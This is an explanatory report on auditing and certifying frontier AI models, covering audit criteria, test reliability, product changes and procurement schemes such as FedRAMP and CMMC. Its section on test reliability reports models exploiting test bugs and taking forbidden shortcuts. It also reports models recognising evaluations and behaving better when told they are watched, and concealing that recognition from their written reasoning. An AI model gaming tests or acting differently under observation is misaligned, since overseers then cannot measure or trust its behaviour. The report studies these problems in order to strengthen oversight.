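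Brundage and colleagues describe a similar tension in audits. Standards that are too rigid lead auditors to tick boxes and miss actual risks, while standards that are too flexible let companies shop for a favourable opinion and auditors do less thorough work. Traditional standards also take years to update, while AI capabilities can change within months. A rule written for chatbots might specify exactly how to test their answers but not cover agents that can run an attack on their own.

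When rules are fixed, people may also do no more than the rules require. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues that New York's law on hiring software gives auditors an incentive to be only as independent as it requires, even if that is not enough to protect the quality of their work. Organisations are also drawn to formal indicators because these are easy to defend. After a disaster, an auditor who followed a checklist can justify her work more easily than one who used her judgement and was wrong.

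Brundage and colleagues propose keeping the goals general and durable while letting the methods change. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) similarly recommends standards based on goals rather than on rules or processes. For the hospital audit, the lasting goal might be that the developer knows, before anyone uses a model, what a determined criminal could do with it. This year's method could be the volunteer trial, and next year's could be a test of an agent that attacks networks without human help. An independent oversight body would inspect the auditors' work and could withdraw their credentials, which would make it riskier to exploit this flexibility.

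This arrangement is sensible for judging danger but unnecessary for much of the rest of an audit. Fixed rules should cover whether a test took place, on which version and on what date, because flexibility there mainly helps companies that did not do the work. Principles are more useful for questions such as whether the test was hard enough, but they depend on an oversight body that can recognise a bad judgement, and frontier AI has no such body yet.

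### Has anyone written the criteria?

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI had no audit criteria that were universally accepted or detailed enough. That still appears true in late November 2026, although several groups have produced some of what an auditor would need.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* has the most detailed list, scoring the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from established practices in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. An auditor could use many of them to judge whether a framework is adequate on paper. But they were designed to rate what companies have written, so a developer could score well with a framework that its staff ignore. AEF-1, the evaluators' standard, governs how outsiders conduct and report an evaluation but does not define a safe result.

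*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, treats the amount of detail that companies must put in their frameworks as a choice the state still has to make. The more detailed a framework is, the more promises auditors can check.

Part of the delay is scientific. The Center for Democracy and Technology observed in September 2026 that it remains notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and that there is little agreement about the key risks. A standards body that set a threshold for cyberattacks today could easily choose the wrong test.

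Without choosing a threshold, a standards body could still require every developer to state its claim in a form that evidence could disprove, record how many versions it tested and how hard the testers tried, and set its decision rule before seeing the results. Auditors could check all of this now, and a few dozen audits would give the standards body much better evidence for setting the threshold.

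## How far can test results be trusted, and for how long?

An auditor can write a good criterion, fix the decision rule in advance and still reach the wrong conclusion about a model. The test may measure the wrong thing, or the model may be capable of more than the testers drew out. Even a correct conclusion may become outdated, because developers keep changing their products after the audit.

### Poor questions and familiar ones

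Many safety tests check only whether a model refuses a single harmful request. In November 2026 Anthropic argued that such tests may not reveal how models behave in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A criminal could start with ordinary questions about hospital networks and ask the harmful one twenty messages later, when the model might answer it. A 99% refusal rate on single requests is very weak evidence of how the model would behave in that conversation.

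The questions may also have appeared in the model's training data. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 78.5%. Because Astra might have learned about the older flaws in training, OpenAI also built a version of the test from flaws of the previous three months. Familiar questions would make a model look more dangerous than it is on a test like ExploitBench, and safer than it is on a test of whether it gives safe medical advice. New questions solve the problem only until they enter a later model's training data.

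A test can also have faults that let a model score well without doing the task. Auditors then have to decide how to treat the affected results, and that decision can matter more than anything else in the report.

### Eleven hours or 270?

METR, the evaluator that reviewed OpenAI and Anthropic, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs or used forbidden strategies more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup.

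METR normally counts these attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Discarding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, with very large uncertainty, and left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

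No regulator has set a limit on time horizons, but a certificate might require a model's time horizon to be below 24 hours. An auditor could apply that limit to the estimate or, as in the volunteer trial, to the upper end of the 95% interval.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval | Result using the estimate | Result using the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | Pass | Fail |
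| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | Fail | Fail |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range | Fail | Fail |

The developer would get its certificate only if the auditor used METR's usual treatment and ignored the uncertainty. That treatment is reasonable for measuring whether a model can do honest software work. It is less suitable for judging danger, because a criminal does not care whether a model follows the rules, and finding bugs in a test environment is a sign of hacking ability. But counting every attempt that exploits such a bug as a success would overstate the danger, because a bug in a test may have no equivalent in a hospital's network.

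METR relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, rather than on the number. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. This judgement was sensible but rested partly on OpenAI's own evidence. METR also warned readers not to treat the work as formal oversight, since OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information.

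### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. A model plays them through a harness, the software that connects it to the test and determines what it can remember between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses from the same day in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

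Astra also cost less to run with the second harness, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% with that harness, well above its best score with the Standard harness.

ARC-AGI-3 is not a safety test, but tests of hacking ability also use harnesses. If a safety framework required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80%, whether Astra needed them would depend on which of the two setups was used, even though its weights were identical in both. A certificate that gave only the pass mark would not show this.

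ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. An auditor looking for dangerous capabilities should choose a setup at least as strong as the product's own, because criminals will have access to that setup. The auditor may also need to test the model with tools that skilled users could add themselves.

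Testers can accidentally fail to draw out a model's full ability, a problem called under-elicitation. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company was surprised by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on the puzzles. The official harness had been discarding the model's private reasoning after every move and dropping its oldest messages once the history grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead of cutting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

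OpenAI had a commercial reason to look for the missing points. In a test for dangerous capabilities, it would have a reason not to look, since a low score would let it release the model with fewer safeguards. The auditor should therefore ask which settings the company uses for the scores it advertises and for its safety tests, and why they differ.

People also tend to leave out the test conditions when they repeat a score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the older model's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admitted that it had made the same comparison. The public summary of an audit should give the test setup next to the score, or readers will make this mistake with safety results too.

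### Models that recognise a test

AI models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models do this, using 413 test sessions and 333 real ones. After each session, they asked the model questions such as whether the interaction seemed to have emerged naturally. Depending on the model, a randomly chosen test was rated more test-like than a randomly chosen real session 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family.

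These scores depended partly on which AI model had taken part in the real sessions. This explained about 11% of the variation and could change the ranking, so Li and colleagues adjusted for it. The scores also measure only what models can do when someone asks. A model might never consider the question unprompted, or might consider it and behave no differently.

The ability to recognize tests appears to be spreading quickly among AI models. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported a research lab's finding that Chinese models had gone from almost no test recognition to nearly the American level within a few months.

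It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares six OpenAI models' results in a safety test with their behaviour in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the test, contrary to what one might expect. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the test was about respecting warnings, and the gap was between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The models' written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

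Many of the models had apparently misunderstood the test's purpose. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they assumed it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen then told the models about the test directly. Saying only that it was a test made no significant difference, but stating the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. This evidence is early, since it comes from six models and the tests only roughly match real cases, but it suggests that a developer could fail an audit because its model misunderstood the test.

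*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports more worrying results from a task that tempted two Anthropic models to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when an added sentence said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed (57% without the sentence and 53% with it). peralice called the work, which took only a couple of days, very tentative. The added sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured, which would fit the finding that a test's apparent purpose affects behaviour more than the mere fact of being tested.

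Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* reports on an Indian team's study of ten models, most of them older. The models followed a given rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers than when told that nobody would, with average gaps of about 5 to 50 points. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned a test. The effect varies between models and tasks, so an auditor cannot apply a standard correction for it.

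Auditors also can't rely on a model's written reasoning to show whether it has recognized them. Transluce, one of the evaluators now working at OpenAI, found in August 2026 that models adapt slightly to who they think they are talking to, and tend to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. Older models sometimes revealed this in their written reasoning. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that newer models no longer do, and said, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

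METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed it and shared the incidents. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. A perfect test result is therefore ambiguous, and METR said that resolving this would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

### What an auditor can do about recognition

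An auditor can make a test more realistic, but this is a temporary solution. According to Infobae, OpenAI said that a setting which seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. A model can recognize even a simulation built from real conversations if a simulated tool returns inconsistent answers. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with adversarial auditing and monitoring of training and real use.

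Comparing tests with real use helps more. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being watched. Steinhardt objected that random samples of real use cannot reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right. The hospital auditor needs to simulate attacks before the release so that she can find problems before a real attack. After the release, she can check anonymised records to see whether the model refuses similar requests as often as it did in her trial.

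An auditor with access to a model's internal activity can also try to suppress its recognition of the test and see whether its behaviour changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues did this with a model they had trained to behave differently in tests. After the adjustment, the model behaved during a test as it did with real users. This is promising, but the researchers already knew about the behaviour they had trained into the model, and an auditor would have to find it first.

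If none of this settles the matter, the evaluator should decline to give a conclusion. At least one outside evaluator has refused to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

### How a product changes after the audit

A developer can change a product's behaviour without training a new model. It can rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), loosen a filter, or let the model use a new tool. It can also fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller set of examples). On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI nearly tripled a score with two settings, without changing the model's weights. If it had added those settings to a product a week after an audit, the auditor's estimate of the model's abilities would already have been much too low.

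A claim can also become false while the product stays the same. Someone may publish a new way around the safeguards, or the developer may reconsider its evidence. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September 2026 and revised the section on alignment six days later. According to the change log, the company expanded on the limits of its work, including that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

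Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the product. It should also define a material change, one large enough to require another examination. After such a change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until the auditor had reviewed the change. Besides holding reviews after new releases and incidents, they would examine things that change slowly, such as safety culture, once or twice a year and monitor the live product automatically.

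An expiry date is still useful as a backstop, because nobody will notice every relevant change. Financial auditors have thresholds for what counts as material, but Brundage and colleagues found no consensus on how large a change in an AI model's capabilities should trigger recertification.

METR has shown how an auditor can extend an earlier conclusion to a new model without repeating the whole evaluation. After evaluating GPT-5, it judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create certain severe risks. When OpenAI produced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR checked whether that reasoning still applied. It found no risk-critical changes in what the model could access, how OpenAI had built it or what its training rewarded, and it measured a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend. The earlier conclusion could therefore stand. This approach takes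 much less effort than a full audit, but it works only if the auditor learns about every change that matters.

### One certificate and three updates

The hospital developer could receive a certificate on 1 March that covers one exact model and its filters, system prompt and tools, and expires on 31 August. The company could then make three updates.

| Date | Update | Auditor's response | Status of the newest version |
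|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | A new system prompt asks for shorter answers | Repeats the automated tests and finds no meaningful difference | Certified, with the new prompt on record |
| 10 May | The model can run code and keep its reasoning between steps | Repeats the volunteer trial, which the model passes on 21 June | Uncertified for six weeks, then certified |
| 1 August | The company fine-tunes the model and installs a cheaper filter | Begins a new audit | Uncertified |

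The May update leaves the weights unchanged but makes the assistant more useful to attackers, so the old trial no longer supports the claim. In August the company changes both the weights and a safeguard. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training examples are harmless, so the auditor cannot assume that the new version refuses harmful requests at least as reliably as the old one.

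A hospital that always used the newest version would have had a valid certificate for 111 of the 184 days, although the certificate would have looked valid throughout. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public tracker that shows each company's current audit conclusions and is updated when they change. The developer could also keep the certified version available, so that hospitals can wait for the result before accepting an update.

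The larger volunteer trial described earlier would cost $480,000 each time, or nearly $6 million a year if repeated monthly. A company could reasonably run a cheap automated test first and repeat the trial only if the results had changed, though it might then miss a danger that the cheap test does not measure. The company should also be able to repair a broken safeguard immediately and have the auditor check it afterwards, because otherwise the certificate would give it a reason to delay the repair and leave hospitals exposed.

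### Is this the model the auditor examined?

A level 2 auditor can begin this check with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. If the company changes even one number in the weights, the fingerprint changes. The auditor can record the fingerprint during the audit and later compare it with that of the model in service.

A matching fingerprint does not cover the filters, prompt or tools unless the auditor records those too. It also does not show whether a change matters. To find out, the auditor can send regular test requests to the live product. If 0.1% of harmful requests normally get through and she sends 1,000 a day, she should expect about one to get through each day. If a faulty update raises the rate to 1%, she should expect about ten. An alarm that sounds when at least five get through in a day would catch the fault on its first day about 97%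 of the time and give a false alarm about once every nine months. These figures assume that the requests are independent, and the alarm covers only the kinds of request she thought to send.

### Can cryptography replace trust?

A dishonest company could still show the auditor one model and serve another, because the company usually operates the computers that produce the fingerprints and logs. Several technical aids are meant to prevent this, but none has yet worked on a frontier model in commercial use.

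A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. The chip can also sign a statement of which software it is running, a process called attestation. An auditor could put secret test questions in the enclave, the company could put its model there, and only the agreed results would come out. The small trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute described earlier used Nvidia H100 chips and a framework from OpenMined, which develops privacy software. The trial is the best demonstration that Brundage and colleagues report, but a frontier model runs across many chips at once, so the protection would have to extend to the connections between them.

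Training records are further from practical use. In one approach, the company saves fingerprints of the training data and of the unfinished model at regular intervals. The auditor later picks a few stretches at random, repeats the training and checks that she gets almost the same model. This could reveal that the company had secretly added dangerous material, but repeating even 1% of a $100 million training run would cost about $1 million. Different hardware also produces small differences in the calculations, so the auditor would have to decide how large a difference is suspicious.

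A company could also train a second model and keep no record of it. To rule that out, auditors would have to account for the company's computing power, a task Brundage and colleagues describe as technically challenging. They want governments, philanthropists and AI companies to pay for research and trials.

Enclaves and training records can establish which model took a test and how the company made that model, but they don't make a bad test informative. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had run inside a perfect enclave, METR would still have had to decide how to count the cheating.

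Developers can adopt the easier parts before the harder technology is ready. A company can calculate a fingerprint for each released model in less than an hour and give it to the auditor along with the filters, prompt and list of tools. In the timeline above, the auditor would then have had a dated record of all three updates, provided the company reported them honestly.

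## Should government contracts depend on certification?

A developer can give its auditor a fingerprint of every model it releases, but nothing requires it to. A large customer could require this as a condition of purchase. Governments buy a great deal of software, and their purchasing departments can usually change their requirements for suppliers without a new law.

### How a certificate enters a purchase

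Suppose a public health agency is taking bids for an AI assistant for its hospitals. It could consider only companies with a current audit, which would give companies a strong reason to get one. But if only two developers have passed, the agency would have little choice of product and little power to bargain over the price.

The agency could instead give audited companies extra points. Suppose price is worth 40 points out of 100, with the lowest bid getting all 40 and higher bids proportionally fewer, and an audit is worth 5. If an unaudited company bids $10 million, an audited rival that scores the same on everything else can win with any bid below about $11.4 million. The agency is in effect willing to pay up to 14% more for the audit, and people can debate whether that is too much or too little.

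An audit can also be a term of the contract. The winner might have six months to complete one, and the agency could withhold part of the payment until it does. This suits a new scheme with few auditors. After six months, though, the hospitals may rely on the assistant so heavily that the agency won't cancel the contract over a missing audit.

A contract can also require the company to keep its certificate valid. American defence contractors have to maintain their cybersecurity status throughout a contract and reaffirm it every year, according to Taft's *Are you CMMC Ready?* Fenwick's *A Contractor’s Primer on New DoD Cybersecurity Certification Requirements* explains that officials must check the status again before they extend a contract. For AI, contracts would have to require renewal when the product changes as well as at set intervals, and they could oblige the developer to keep the certified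 version available while the new version is being certified.

The main argument for making government contracts depend on certification is that one big buyer can create a market for audits. In mid-2025 the US defence department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A level 2 audit costing $1 million would be half a percent of that maximum. The company could then show the audit's conclusions to banks, insurers and foreign governments at almost no extra cost, and audit firms could hire specialists because they expected steady work. Legislators could also watch a scheme operate before deciding whether to impose it on everyone.

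### FedRAMP and the product nobody could refuse

The largest working example is FedRAMP, which checks the security of cloud services for American federal agencies. Before it existed, each agency vetted a service separately, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same requirements differently. ProPublica describes FedRAMP's principle as "do once, use many times", meaning that agencies can reuse one review.

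On the traditional route, the company hires an outside assessor, who tests the service against federal security requirements. FedRAMP reviews the evidence and, if satisfied, lists the service in a public marketplace. Any agency can reuse the evidence, but under FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) it must still authorise the service itself before using it. FedRAMP now calls its own decision a "certification" to avoid confusion with the agency's approval, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). This division of labour is sensible because a central office can judge a service's security once, while a weather agency and a nuclear agency may reasonably accept different risks.

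GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, found that FedRAMP authorisations rose by 60% between 2019 and 2023. Nine agencies nonetheless told GAO that they were using services FedRAMP had not authorised, despite the requirement to do so. Most estimates of the cost of one approval fell between $69,000 and $400,000, according to Nextgov's *GSA, OMB lag on FedRAMP improvements, GAO finds* (2024), and agencies and suppliers complained that reviewers still duplicated each other's work.

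The programme has since become much faster. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP and does much of the government's buying, says the programme approved 49 services in fiscal 2024 and 114 in fiscal 2025 by July (GSA, 2025). GSA estimates that approval now takes about five weeks, down from more than a year (Nextgov, *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year*, 2025). A new route called 20x relies on measurable evidence, some of which software can check automatically. FedRAMP has opened it to all cloud providers (*Propelling Change*, 2026) and will stop taking new applications under the old route in June 2027.

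These figures measure speed and volume, but they don't show whether certified services suffer fewer breaches. Reviews could be faster because of better tools or because of less scrutiny. FedRAMP has about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. Former staff told ProPublica that the program had become little more than a rubber stamp, while GSA says it has strengthened oversight.

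ProPublica's main example is GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data. In 2020 FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams showing where the service encrypted data as it moved between servers. Microsoft supplied only part of what they wanted, and the review lasted most of five years. According to a former reviewer, two assessors Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, privately told FedRAMP that they could not get the information they needed either. Kratos says it stands by its official assessment. Agencies could use the product during the review, and it spread through the government and the defence industry.

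By late 2024, FedRAMP's reviewers still lacked confidence in the security of Microsoft's cloud service. They authorised it with a warning to buyers, largely because so much of the federal government already depended on it. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams reviewers wanted. That complaint is partly fair, since criteria should be clear before a review begins, but reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied the same detail.

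An AI purchasing scheme could easily repeat this failure. If hospitals can use an assistant while its audit is under way, the developer benefits from delay, because each new hospital that adopts the assistant makes it harder for the agency to refuse certification. The agency should therefore limit use to a small trial until the auditor reports. Products already in wide use need a different rule, such as barring new users until the supplier answers the auditor's questions.

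### Who checks a defence contractor?

The defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried to go further with its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). CMMC applies to contractors that handle government information, with stricter checks for more sensitive material. Contracts for off-the-shelf products are exempt.

| Level | Information | Security requirements | Checks as designed | Checks since July 2026 |
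|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | Self-assessment every year | Unchanged |
| 2 | Sensitive but unclassified information | 110 | Self-assessment, or an outside assessor every three years | Self-assessment every three years |
| 3 | The most valuable unclassified information | The same 110 and 24 more | Government assessment every three years | Suspended |

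A level 2 contractor can receive a conditional pass with some requirements unmet, but must fix them within 180 days. A senior official must also affirm every year that the company still complies. If nobody does, the Department of War treats the assessment as lapsed.

The department introduced CMMC in 2020, cut it from five levels to three in 2021, and then spent years writing the regulations, according to HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026). Self-assessments began in November 2025. Outside assessments were due to follow a year later, but the department suspended them on 13 July 2026. Contracting officers had to remove the outside and government assessments from new solicitations and, over time, from existing contracts, according to National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026). The underlying security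 requirements stayed in force, and the government can still inspect selected companies itself.

The main reason was the cost of compliance, which Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, called "prohibitive", especially for small businesses. Lyndon Lattie told a congressional hearing on 18 November that an assessment would cost his five-person company just under $200,000, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

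However, Lattie's figure included preparation and repairs as well as the assessor's fee. The department leaves the cost of the security controls out of its own estimates because contractors that handle sensitive information already had to have them, as Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025) points out. Some of the cost that companies blame on certification therefore comes from an older rule. Lattie wanted to keep the standard but have officials mark sensitive information more precisely, so that fewer companies would need the expensive checks. He said the department's reform task force had reached the same conclusion.

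SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that more than 1,100 organisations and individuals responded when the department asked for views, and over half supported the pause. Companies that dislike the expense had an obvious reason to respond. A survey by Redspin, which sells CMMC assessments and so has the opposite interest, found that 78% of contractors were still working towards certification or already had it. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports that only about 11% of subcontractors said the larger firms they supply had paused their own requirements, though most had heard nothing either way. This is weak evidence that private buyers can sustain demand for certification after the government stops requiring it, because many of those contractors may expect the rule to return.

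Self-assessment is cheaper, but it depends on companies telling the truth. In November 2026 the defence and aerospace contractors ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million to settle claims that they had knowingly failed to meet cybersecurity requirements. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the Justice Department alleged that they had submitted inaccurate assessments and, for long periods, had no written security plans for their systems. There was no trial, and the government did not identify any breach.

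The False Claims Act, the law behind the case, gives a purchasing rule force because a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment may owe up to three times the government's loss. But the settlement came almost nine years after the alleged conduct began in January 2018. An outside assessor who asked to see a security plan would probably have found that there was none.

The department still supports private certification in some areas. In September 2026 it ordered its staff to accept an accounting firm's certification of a contractor's business systems instead of doing a separate review, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting* (2026). Contractors welcome a certificate that replaces a government inspection, but CMMC's outside assessments added an inspection that many companies had never faced.

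### A cheaper certificate in Britain

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme requires much less. Since 2014 it has covered five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, protection against malicious software, and limits on who can access what. For the basic certificate, the company answers a questionnaire, a senior person signs it, and an outside body checks the answers, at a cost of roughly £300 to £600. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the company's computers. Both certificates last a year. The government requires a certificate for some central contracts, including many that involve personal data.

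The British government says organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims, though much of that gap could be due to selection. Researchers at Lancaster University avoided this problem by testing 200 known vulnerabilities on small firms' computer networks, with and without the controls. The controls blocked most of the attacks and weakened most of the rest. This is good evidence that the controls work against common attacks when a company applies them, but it doesn't show how many certified companies do.

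Cyber Essentials is cheap because experts already agree on what stops an ordinary hacker, and one short list of protections suits almost every office. No such list exists for frontier AI. The cheapest useful equivalent would be a signed declaration of which model the government is buying, which tests the developer ran on it and when, with the records checked by an outsider. A small supplier could afford this, though it would provide little evidence of how dangerous the model is.

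### What applies to AI purchases now

FedRAMP is the main outside check on AI services that US federal agencies buy through the cloud. In August 2025, GSA began giving AI products priority for FedRAMP review (GSA, 2025). FedRAMP assesses how well a supplier protects an agency's data, so an AI assistant could be certified even if it would help a criminal attack a hospital.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget has set AI purchasing policy in two memoranda, neither of which makes an outside safety audit a condition of sale. M-25-22, from April 2025, mainly covers competition, control of government data, and a preference for American products. M-26-04, from December 2025, requires contracts for language models to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and directs agencies to ask suppliers for documents such as model cards and acceptable-use policies.

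GSA has also proposed a standard contract clause. The first draft, in March 2026, would have overridden a seller's own commercial terms, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), and companies initially had seven days to comment. GSA extended the deadline and postponed the clause, then published a revision in June. The new version covers safeguarding data in large language models and would impose "substantial obligations" on contractors that process government data with them, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The clause was still a proposal on 3 August, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement submitted its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

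The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, comes closer to addressing frontier risks. Section 1513 requires the department to write a security framework for the AI it acquires, covering dangers such as tampering, poisoned training data and theft, and to include the framework in contract rules. The framework may be an extension of CMMC. But seven months after the act became law, the department suspended the part of CMMC that requires outside checks, so a framework built on it today would rely mostly on what developers report about themselves. If the framework copied CMMC's exemption for off-the-shelf products, it might also fail to cover a standard chatbot subscription. Another provision of the act requires a team within the department to develop a common way of assessing AI models, which would be a government evaluation and not a certificate.

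California has relied on disclosure. Bidders for state contracts must say whether their product includes generative AI and complete a factsheet about it. In March 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state departments to recommend new certifications for AI suppliers, in which companies would certify themselves by attesting to their own safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. The order leaves out most of what safety frameworks cover, such as the risk that a model could help someone make biological weapons.

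South Korea has the clearest legal preference for certified products. Article 30 of its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, supports voluntary safety certification by private bodies and requires public agencies that want to use "high-impact" AI to give priority consideration to certified products. The act defines high-impact AI by its use, in areas such as healthcare, energy and hiring. A hospital assistant could therefore benefit from the preference, but a general-purpose model does not qualify merely because it is very capable. Article 30 does not set how much weight priority should carry, and agencies can still buy an uncertified product after considering certified ones first.

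No purchasing rule in these three places yet requires a frontier developer to pass an outside audit of its safety framework. Governments have mostly asked for data security, documents and promises, which existing schemes such as ISO/IEC 42001 partly cover.

### Where a buyer's influence runs out

A purchasing rule doesn't apply to developers that don't sell to the government, and it may cover only part of the work of those that do. Companies already make government versions of their products, and an agency that asks for an audit of "the product" will get an audit of that version alone. To learn more, the agency would have to require an audit of the whole organisation, which a company might refuse if the contract is small.

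The contracts may be very small. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year of access to their chatbots for $1. The companies evidently wanted something other than immediate revenue, such as prestige and the chance of larger contracts later. These benefits matter, but a company might give them up if an audit threatened to delay a major launch.

The government may have less bargaining power than the developer. If only three companies make a model good enough for a military task and one fails its audit, officials will be under pressure to grant an exception. They would be in a stronger position if, before any dispute arose, they kept at least two suppliers and made it easy to move data and software between them.

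Officials can also abolish a purchasing rule quickly. The defence department spent more than five years preparing CMMC's outside assessments and suspended them in a day. An audit firm that had hired staff for the expected work had little warning, since the suspension required no legislative vote. A statute takes longer to pass, but companies and auditors can plan around it with more confidence.

Purchasing terms can also serve political aims. The neutrality requirement in M-26-04 comes from President Trump's 2025 order on "woke AI" and has little to do with cyberattacks or loss of control. In February 2026, Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) notes that GSA's first draft clause followed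 this "very public breakup". The draft would have required suppliers to let the government use their systems for any lawful purpose. A buyer with that much influence could make a developer remove a restriction that an auditor had counted as a safeguard.

Governments can reduce this risk by taking safety criteria from a statute or an outside standards body, applying them to every bidder, and keeping them separate from terms about political content. A determined administration could still ignore the criteria, but it would have to do so openly. States might also set different purchasing rules from the federal government. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own audit duties on frontier developers, but it would not change state purchasing rules.

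### Tiers and shared audits

The most practical objection to requiring certification is its fixed cost, and CMMC shows how much political damage such costs can do. A frontier developer can easily afford a level 1 audit, but the same audit could bankrupt a ten-person company that sells hospitals an appointment-booking tool built on the developer's model.

That company should not have to audit the model. The developer can pay for one audit of the model and of its own organisation, and the small company can answer only for what it added, such as its prompts, filters and handling of patient records. The health agency could then base its requirements on how each product is used. A tool that drafts leaflets might need only a signed declaration. One that reads patient records would also need an outside security certificate. An agent that can change settings on a hospital's network would need a level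 2 audit of the model's developer and a test of the agent itself.

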